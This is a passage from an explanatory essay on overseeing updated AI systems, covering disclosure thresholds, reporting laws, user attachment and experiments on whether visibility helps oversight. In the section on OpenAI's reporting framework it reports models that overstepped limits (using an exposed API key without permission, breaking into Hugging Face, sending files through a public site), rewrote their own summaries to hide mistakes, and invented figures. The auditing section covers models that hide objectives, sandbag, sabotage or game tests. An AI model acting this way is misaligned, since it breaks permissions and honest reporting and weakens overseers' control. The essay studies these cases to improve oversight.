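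People overseeing a model can also approve the update process in advance, as the FDA does. The FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. For a service like Cursor's, a named person could approve the scoring rules, the tests and the limits on total change. Software could then release versions within those limits and stop releasing them if a measure went outside the limits. Only the named person could restart releases. Customers who need stability could stay on a pinned version.

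This arrangement would let some bad versions reach users between reviews. That may be acceptable for a code editor, where a programmer can usually reject a suggestion or restore an earlier copy of the file. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give reviewers more versions to compare.

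In medicine, the outcomes needed to judge a version of a model can take longer to arrive than any review takes, so hiring more reviewers would not be enough. A hospital would have to update the model less often, or limit frequent updates to changes it can check against cases whose outcomes it already knows.

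## Telling users, auditors and regulators what has changed

A hospital that has approved an update still has to inform the doctors who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley reject both announcing every change and announcing none. Doctors don't have time to read every announcement, so they would miss important ones. A system updated as often as Cursor's would produce about 34 announcements a week. But if the developer announces nothing, doctors will keep relying on the system in ways that suited the old version. Stopping updates would avoid the problem, but the model would fit its patients less and less well as they changed. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes to announce, when, and to whom.

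### A rule for deciding what to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal starts from limits that the provider sets before release. A change outside those limits, such as a substantial modification under EU law, leads to a new assessment, a rollback or some other escalation. They are mainly concerned with changes inside the limits, which are lawful but can still surprise a user.

The provider writes a trustworthiness profile for the system:

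*P* = {(*d*₁, *m*₁), …, (*d*ₙ, *m*ₙ)}

Each *d* is a property, such as accuracy, robustness to changed inputs or the effectiveness of human oversight, and each *m* is the procedure for measuring it. Measuring every property at time *t* gives a list of numbers, **m**(*t*). A function *L* then assigns that list to one of a few levels:

*T*(*t*) = *L*(**m**(*t*))

In the simplest illustration, the profile contains only accuracy, and three levels are divided at 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 stays in the top level. If its accuracy falls to 0.89, the system drops a level and the provider has to act.

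For updates that leave the level unchanged, the rule is

if Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*tᵢ*)) > ε, disclose the update

Here *t*₀ is the time of deployment, *tᵢ* is the time of the update, and Δ is the distance between the two lists of measurements. The simplest way to calculate Δ is to add up the absolute differences. The provider sets the threshold ε low enough that a system can exceed it while staying at the same level.

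Ferrario and Hatherley prefer distinct levels to a continuous score because small fluctuations in the score could keep triggering reassessments. Distinct levels don't entirely solve this. If the boundary between two levels is an accuracy of 0.9, a system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 would keep crossing it. A provider could prevent that by lowering the level only when accuracy falls to 0.89 and restoring it only when accuracy climbs back to 0.91.

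### The stroke example

Their medical example is a system for emergency stroke care. It analyses brain scans, including blood-flow maps, and details such as the patient's age and when symptoms began. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring her to a specialist centre, or monitoring her. Doctors have no time to study the model, so they rely on what they have learned about its behaviour over eight months of use.

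New software on the hospitals' scanners then alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly and the level stays the same. But the new version weighs the blood-flow maps differently, recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and changes its recommendation in more of the borderline cases.

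Ferrario and Hatherley give no figures, but invented ones show how the rule would work.

| Measure | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The distance is 0.14, so a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a notice. If the provider had left the last row out of the profile, the distance would be 0.02 and the doctors would get no notice. What the provider measures therefore matters at least as much as the threshold, and the rule can't detect a change in a group of patients missing from the profile.

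Once the rule triggers, a short banner in the system shows doctors the date of the update and warns that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping the banner opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. A fuller log goes to the people responsible for governance.

Ferrario and Hatherley also consider who would be accountable if something went wrong. Four days after the update, a registrar keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. Under their proposal, either the hospital would have a record that she received and acknowledged a notice, or the provider would have to defend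 its decision that the change was too small to announce.

Such a record would make a later review easier, but it would prove only that the notice reached her. A registrar may dismiss a banner during an emergency without taking it in, and the hospital could then use her acknowledgement to shift the blame onto her.

### Choosing the threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley say that no single method determines the right measures and thresholds, and ask providers to justify their choices case by case. They leave it to future work to make the formal choices and to test how different notices affect users. A hospital would face several difficulties as soon as it tried the rule.

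Chance can trigger a report of a change even when the model's behaviour has stayed the same. Suppose a hospital estimates the transfer rate from 200 patients over 75 before an update and another 200 afterwards, and the true rate is 30% both times. The two estimates will differ by more than five percentage points over a quarter of the time. Running both versions of the model on the same patients removes most of this noise.

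Another problem is that the rule compares every update with the system as first deployed. The table applies a five-point threshold only to the transfer rate.

| Version | Transfer rate over 75 | Distance from original | Change from previous version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | | | |
| Update 1 | 42% | 12 points | +12 points | Notice |
| Update 2 | 43% | 13 points | +1 point | Notice |
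| Update 3 | 31% | 1 point | −12 points | No notice |

Doctors get a notice about the trivial second update but none about the third, which reverses the behaviour they have just got used to. A complete rollback would have a distance of zero, so it would never trigger a notice. The provider could fix this by also comparing each update with the last version it told users about.

The provider also benefits from a high threshold, since notices lead to questions and complaints. If it sent its measurements to the hospital, the hospital could set its own threshold, based on how large a change must be to alter what its staff do. For example, a threshold of 15 points is too high if a rise of 10 points in transfers would fill the specialist centre's beds.

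### What a useful notice contains

Ferrario and Hatherley list four kinds of information to disclose: changes in performance, especially for particular groups; changes in behaviour, such as how often the system makes each recommendation; changes in the conditions for which the provider has validated the system; and the reason for the update, in plain language. How much of this information a reader needs depends on their job.

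| Reader | What she needs | Where she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or other user | Which answers may differ from before, for whom, and what to do about it | In the system, at the moment of use |
| Hospital or other business customer | The date in advance, results for each group of patients, any change in output format, how long the old version will stay available, and how to postpone the update or go back | Sent to a named person with time to run tests |
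| Auditor | Exact identifiers for both versions, the test cases and full results, the calculation behind the decision to disclose or not, and access to both versions | In a permanent record |
| Regulator | Whether the change was part of an approved plan, whether it affects compliance, any known harm, and who approved it | In a filing that the provider has to keep accurate |

A single document can't serve all four, because an auditor needs enough detail to check what it says, and a doctor would not finish reading a document that detailed.

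An update card, issued with each new version, would put much of this information in a standard form. Hatherley discusses a broader practice, dynamic model reporting, in which the documentation changes with the model. He also considers explanations of why a new version gives a different answer from the old one.

Suppose the stroke system recommends transfer above a score of 0.50, and an update raises an 80-year-old patient's score from 0.44 to 0.56. An analyst runs both versions on the patient's data and finds that the blood-flow map accounts for 0.10 of the rise and age for 0.02. The analyst could then tell the doctor that the recommendation changed mainly because the new version gives more weight to the pattern of blood flow in the patient's map.

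Hatherley concludes that each of these strategies has significant limitations or introduces new risks. Cards can go out of date because developers often fail to revise their documentation when they update a model. Cards also describe groups of patients, so they can't explain a surprising answer about one patient. An explanation that compares two versions has to be faithful to both, and someone has to keep the old version running. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, and a doctor who sees two answers may pick the one she already favoured.

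Hatherley also suggests update compatibility, which means constraining the update so that the system keeps behaving the same way where continuity matters. This leaves less to explain, but the constraint can reduce the improvement the developer wanted.

### What developers publish

Developers already publish some good notices. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an unfavourable comparison that a marketing page would have left out. Anthropic's fallback notice for Claude Fable 5 appears beside the affected answer, so it reaches the person who needs it, which the model's system card did not.

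Both companies wrote these documents for the release of a named model. Changes made under an existing name, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update or Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, are easier to miss.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest survey of what companies disclose, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The latest edition covers 13 companies. The average score fell to 40, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to aicatnews' summary, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

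That fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI and Midjourney. Both changes can lower an average. Scores may also depend on a company's willingness to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled them for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

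The larger limitation for an overseer is that the Index scores one flagship model per company at a single point in time. It assessed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both of which now have successors. A company could score well for documenting its flagship thoroughly and still change the model the next month without telling anyone.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the framework defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. OpenAI's staff decide whether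 to publish it. Each case goes into one of three tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, perhaps involving people outside OpenAI | None |

OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully fixed the problem. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in the system card for a new model.

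In two of the six cases, models tampered with the summaries they write to keep track of long tasks. An unreleased model added instructions telling itself to ignore its usual constraints, and models in the GPT-5.6 series, while still in training, added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In the third case, a model asked for earnings figures found an exposed API key (a code that gives software access to a service), used it without permission, and invented the figures when it still could not get them. In the fourth, a model worked out a correct answer about the sizes of lakes, then uploaded its file to the internet so that it could cite a source. In the fifth, models used a software repository as a message board. In the sixth, agents exchanged files through a public website although their task allowed only local files.

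Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August for the cases it lists, so OpenAI took between 38 and 114 days to publish them. The Indian Express dates what appears to be the lake case to October 2025. If that is right, OpenAI discovered it about seven months later. Meeting the new targets would be a clear improvement for simple cases.

The most serious cases have no target date for publication. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident would have gone into the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A long investigation may be necessary, but OpenAI could still commit to publishing a short first notice by a fixed date.

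The reports also don't show whether a new version is better or worse than the last. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries in one case, but to compare versions, an overseer would need to know how many summaries OpenAI checked and how many the previous version altered. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. They are more useful as a list of things to test. For example, a company whose agents summarize their own work now has a reason to check whether its next version tampers with those summaries.

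Gulf News points out that the framework is voluntary and that OpenAI runs it, so outsiders can't see which cases the company decides not to publish. OpenAI says that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of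 their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", and it doesn't require a comparison with the previous version. A developer could therefore comply fully and still leave a customer unable to tell what has changed.

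New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before then. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also keep information current for companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the training data. These requirements are closer to a continuing duty to report changes than California's rule is, but most of the documentation isn't public.

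A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model would rarely take on these duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. For most updates that train a model on new data, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are more relevant than its rules on general-purpose models.

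### When users are attached to the old version

These laws don't require a company to warn people before a chatbot's manner changes. Some users care more about such a change than about any test score. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied these users' reactions.

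The researchers studied two updates. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering. The researchers collected 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change and used a language model to classify each post's mood and whether it described a loss. Two of them checked 350 of the posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

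| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |
| Effect size for sadness | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Effect size for poor mental health | 1.72 | 0.63 |

The effect sizes, which are differences between averages divided by the usual spread, come from El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* In the Replika forum, the share of negative posts was high on 29 of the 30 days after the update. Users wrote that they had lost their companions, or that the company had "lobotomised" them.

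The study measured posts, not people, and made no clinical assessments. Upset users may post more than contented ones, which would raise the share of negative posts even if most users didn't mind the change. De Freitas also acknowledges that Reddit users are not typical.

The team also ran seven surveys, with 1,452 participants. In the main one, Replika users imagined losing their companion and expected to grieve more than they would for a car, a favourite app or any other inanimate object in the comparison. But people may misjudge how they would feel. The review article *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey carried out soon after the real Replika update. Users who felt that their companion had become a different character reported more mourning and worse well-being, though this correlation can't show which caused the other.

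Users reacted more mildly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced beforehand, than to the change in Replika, which came without warning. The study can't establish that the announcement made the difference, because the two products serve different purposes and the changes were different too. An announcement does give people time to prepare. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese network Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, notes that users can save information, plan a move to another service or discuss substitutes before the original disappears. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots should end.

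De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth. Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff advise companies to consult users before changing a companion app, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais*. Consulting users seems safer, because excessive warmth was part of what was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a company that had promised never to reduce warmth could not have fixed the model. If the old version isn't dangerous, a company can warn users in plain words that the chatbot will sound different, and keep the old version available for a few weeks.

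### The case for keeping changes secret

Security is one serious reason for developers not to disclose everything. If a developer announces that a new version is worse at refusing requests for malicious code, criminals will read the announcement too. Software companies often fix security flaws before publishing the details. A developer could likewise tell regulators and the most exposed customers first, and tell the public once a fix is in place. The delay needs a fixed limit, or the developer could use a slow repair as a reason never to publish.

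A list of newly added training data could also reveal trade secrets, such as what a company has learned to do and where it bought its material. This is a good argument against publishing the list, but a weak one against describing the change in behaviour, which competitors can observe by using the product. The doctor needs to know that transfer recommendations have risen for patients over 75, which she can learn without seeing any training records. An auditor who has to trace the cause needs the data, but she can examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

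Disclosure can also help people get round a system's controls, because some users who know exactly what triggers a safeguard will reword their requests until they get through. A safeguard that weakens answers without telling the user, like the one Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5, makes that harder. But it also weakens the answers given to legitimate users caught by mistake, who have no reason to distrust them. Telling users that the safeguard has acted, but not what triggered it, protects legitimate users while revealing much less than the full rule would. Test questions raise a similar problem, because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. Auditors can keep the questions private and publish the subjects they covered and the results.

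California's law takes a similar approach. Developers may remove passages from their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore at least learn that something is missing, and can ask a regulator to check whether the removal was justified.

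## Whether visibility improves human oversight

Notices, explanations and audits are based on the assumption that people who see more of a system will oversee it better. Researchers can test this by giving people different information about the same model, or by changing the model while people are using it. They then count how often people follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

### A more accurate model and a worse team

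Hatherley's claim that an update can harm the joint performance of people and models is based on *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers hired online workers to play a game. In each of 150 rounds, a player saw an object and a recommendation from an AI called Marvin, which labelled the object defective or not defective. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, which players could learn because they saw the result of each round.

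A player who accepted Marvin's label won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing that round. At first, Marvin labeled 80% of objects correctly, so accepting every label earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who had learned the rule would reject only the wrong labels and earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

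After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made only some of the old version's mistakes, for example only those on small blue squares. This update improved the players' results. For another group, the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had labelled correctly. Until they learned the new rule, these players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

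The payments show how this can happen. Suppose all the new version's mistakes, 15% of objects, fall among the 80% that a player has learned to accept. If she keeps to her old rule, she correctly accepts 65% of objects and wrongly accepts 15%, so she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object instead of 3.2. After the other update, the same rule would still earn her 3.2 cents per object.

Mistakes had serious consequences in the game, as they often do in medicine, but players learned immediately whether they had been right. A doctor may wait months to find out, so she would relearn more slowly. The experiment compared different updates, not different notices, so it is strong evidence that an unexplained update can do harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm a notice would prevent.

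### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

In the earlier test on 1,000 past cases, the old diagnostic model got 800 right and the new one got 740 of those right as well, a score of 92.5%. For patients over 80, the new model kept only 30 of the old model's 80 right answers, or 37.5%. For everyone else, it kept 710 of 720, or 98.6%. A doctor on a geriatric ward would have to relearn when to trust the model, while most of her colleagues would hardly notice the update.

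The score is meaningful only when compared with 85%, the new version's accuracy, which is what the score would be if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. The score doesn't count the 110 old mistakes that the new version corrected, so a hospital should read it alongside overall accuracy.

Harm to a particular user also depends on which of the model's advice she follows. If a doctor has always ignored its advice on patients over 80, an update that makes the model worse for that group doesn't harm her. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for one person, counting only the cases in which she trusts the model. A developer with thousands of users can't track each person's habits, so the general score counts every case.

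Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. The team trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital. The new models ranked cases better in every comparison, but their compatibility scores were between 40% and 76%. Most updates add a smaller proportion of new data, so these scores may be lower than usual.

A developer can raise the score by changing the training loss:

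*L*(new) = *L* + λ × *L* × [1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0]

With λ = 1, an example that the old version got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong. In the team's experiments, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. This remedy can improve people's decisions without showing them anything new about the model.

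### When a transparent model hides its mistakes

Showing people how a model works can also make their decisions worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which added up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and, in one version, six other features.

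Participants who saw the short, two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those prices no more closely than other participants did, even though doing so would have helped them. The formula added too much for each bathroom ($350,000), so the researchers included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model priced far too high. The table compares how well people corrected that price with and without the formula. The effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics.

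| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole United States | Corrected less, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 999 | People first estimated every price without the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Corrected less, by about 0.4 |
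| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout | No significant difference |

These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. The researchers attribute them to the formula distracting people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm disappeared when a message drew people's attention to the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people might also have fixed on their own guess at the model's prediction, but that can't fully explain the harm, which persisted when the researchers removed the guessing step.

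The formula did help the researchers, who could see from it that the model would overvalue bathrooms and used this to choose apartments on which it would fail. They had time to study the formula and were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A hospital might likewise do better to show a model's internals to the people who test it, and to warn doctors when a patient is unlike those the model was trained on.

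### Trials with language models

Newer trials give people explanations in words. To interpret the results, researchers have to separate good reliance from bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first decision to follow wrong advice. The opposite error is keeping a wrong first decision when the advice is correct. If the first decision and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the model.

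Explanations can make people rely more on a model without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations followed the predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

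Just seeing a model's answers can have a similar effect. In one test on low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but not well enough to be a reliable check. This over-reliance did not appear when the researchers instead gave people smaller parts of the task without the model's answers.

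Explanations work better when people can check them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some of the examples contained a single planted error.

| Format | Found the planted error | Flagged an error in correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
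| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller problems, solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The other two formats did worse than plain steps on every measure in the table. Participants most often chose the format with smaller problems as best for critical evaluation, although it produced the most false alarms. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation will help them.

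The advantage over direct answers is probably overstated, since it is hard to plant or find an error in an answer with hardly any steps. The experiment was also small. Each participant judged each format once when looking for errors, so the difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% is probably about three people. The gap between plain steps and plans in finding errors is too large to dismiss for that reason. But an error in the written reasoning is useful evidence about the model only if the reasoning is faithful, which this experiment did not test.

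Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in one task, people who received explanations were the least likely to recover from the model's errors, though the differences were not statistically significant. In another task, those who received explanations were the most likely both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. So a hospital can't assume that explanations that helped radiologists will also help nurses with sepsis alerts.

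*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who reported more trust in a model's reasoning, and more agreement with it, detected fewer errors in it. Trust may make people careless, or people may keep trusting the reasoning because they missed its errors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers measured error detection without controlling it. It does show that asking doctors whether they trust an explanation is no substitute for testing whether they catch its mistakes.

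Few of these participants resembled hospital staff. A review of reliance research, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found that about a third of the studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one. It also warns that results from online workers may not apply to professionals, and that studies are hard to compare because researchers measure reliance in so many ways. Professionals might catch more errors because they know the subject, or fewer because they have less time for each case.

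### What expert auditors find

Auditors may gain more from seeing inside a model than ordinary users do, because their job is to look for faults. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, tested auditors on a model that, like the one that put chocolate in recipes, hid its objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the objective.

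This result is encouraging because an objective that a model denies is harder to detect than most faulty updates. But with four teams and one model, researchers can't tell how much the teams' access helped and how much their skill did. They also can't repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer.

An exercise by Taylor and colleagues in the same year had a less encouraging result. It used models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify these models. This makes sense because a model that pretends to be weak can produce the same answers as one that is weak.

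Researchers have replaced the human teams with language-model agents to run many more audits. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted. With agents, researchers can also measure what each tool adds by running the same audit with and without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate the 56 models in AuditBench for hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

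| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the target must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri held with the target | 30.9% |
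| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations or weights. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But with models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse using these tools than using ordinary chat.

An audit can fail even when a tool finds the right evidence. In one case, the model had a hidden habit of writing code that merely returned the answers a test expected. A sparse autoencoder gave the auditing agent a good clue, showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the habit. Agents also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, without a second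 model to write the texts, the agent never used it.

A misleading tool can do more harm than an unused one. When researchers shifted models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those confessions. With Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own and missed behaviours it usually found through chat.

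Internal tools can still help in particular cases. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But two of the tools that use only outputs each succeeded in 15. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that activation oracles have not yet given auditing agents clear gains in practice.

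More capable agents may make better use of internal tools, so this ranking could change. The test is also lenient, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, but an auditor who doesn't know whether anything is hidden also has to avoid reporting a problem in a sound model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hides its aims. Five models are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

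All these audits looked for behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Whether seeing is necessary, replaceable or misleading

The game with Marvin counts against a general version of Hatherley's argument that users need to understand why an update changed a model's answers. Players never saw Marvin's reasoning, but they recovered after the update by learning where it now failed. To learn this, they needed to see the result of every round. Oversight therefore requires some visibility, but often this means seeing outputs and outcomes rather than the model's internals.

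The reliability objection is the stronger claim that outcome testing can replace explanation. The success of the output-only tools in AuditBench supports this claim, as does the compatibility score, which requires only answers and known diagnoses. But the choice of test matters, since the version of Marvin that made players worse off would have passed a test of average accuracy. Sandbagging models are a harder problem for this view because their test results are false. An overseer has the best reason to look inside a model when she suspects that it behaves differently during testing, or when outcomes will arrive too late to be useful.

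Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected in 2018 to relying on transparency at all, arguing that people can see a system without knowing how it works or being able to govern it. A display of a system's workings can then give false assurance. The apartment experiments are good evidence that this can happen, since in three of the four, people who saw the model's formula corrected its inflated price less than people who did not. But the harm went away when people received a warning, so the experiments support better design more than secrecy.

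Audits can give false assurance too. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent found the behaviour in an average of 22.2% of audits. A clean result from such an audit would lower the chance of a hidden fault only from 10% to about 8%. With the best tool on the easiest models, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.5%. An overseer who reads that a model "passed an audit" can't tell which figure is closer to the truth unless the auditor also reports how often the method finds known faults.

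### From seeing a fault to stopping it

Evidence of a fault leads to a correction only if someone recognises the fault and has the power to act on it. Suppose the overseers of a hospital's AI system see evidence of 80% of its faults, recognise half of those, and can stop the system in half of the cases they recognise. They would then stop it for 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of its faults. Showing them evidence of every fault would raise this to 25%, while giving them the power to act on every fault they recognise would raise it to 40%.

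Checking a model's answer takes time. Lim and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped only when people could verify the answer, and people did so only when it took little effort. A doctor with two minutes for each patient will not work through a page of reasoning, however faithful it is. A hospital that wants her to check the model has to give her fewer cases or select the few that most need checking. It can also ask for her own diagnosis before she sees the model's. In the third apartment experiment, where people made their own estimates first, the formula did no measurable harm, although the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of that step.

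It also takes skill, and medical knowledge is only part of that skill. The doctor needs practice on cases the model gets wrong, because she can't learn its weak points from a run of right answers. After an update, she needs new practice cases chosen from the regressions. The players in Marvin's game got this practice by losing money, but a hospital can use old cases with known diagnoses.

Oversight also requires the authority to act on what people see. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, whereas the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained. Staff noticed a problem in both cases, but only Michigan's decision-makers acted on their concerns in time to spare users. A doctor has less authority than her formal role suggests if she must justify every disagreement with a model but never has to justify agreeing with it.

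The person with that authority also needs independence. A developer's staff usually know the model best and have the most access to it, but their employer loses money when they delay a release. Anthropic used the saboteurs to test its own auditing methods, and an outside team might have built saboteurs that Anthropic's auditors did not expect. An outside auditor who depends on the developer for access and future contracts has a similar conflict of interest. A hospital or regulator can reduce that conflict by choosing and paying the auditor itself, and by requiring the developer to provide the access the audit needs.
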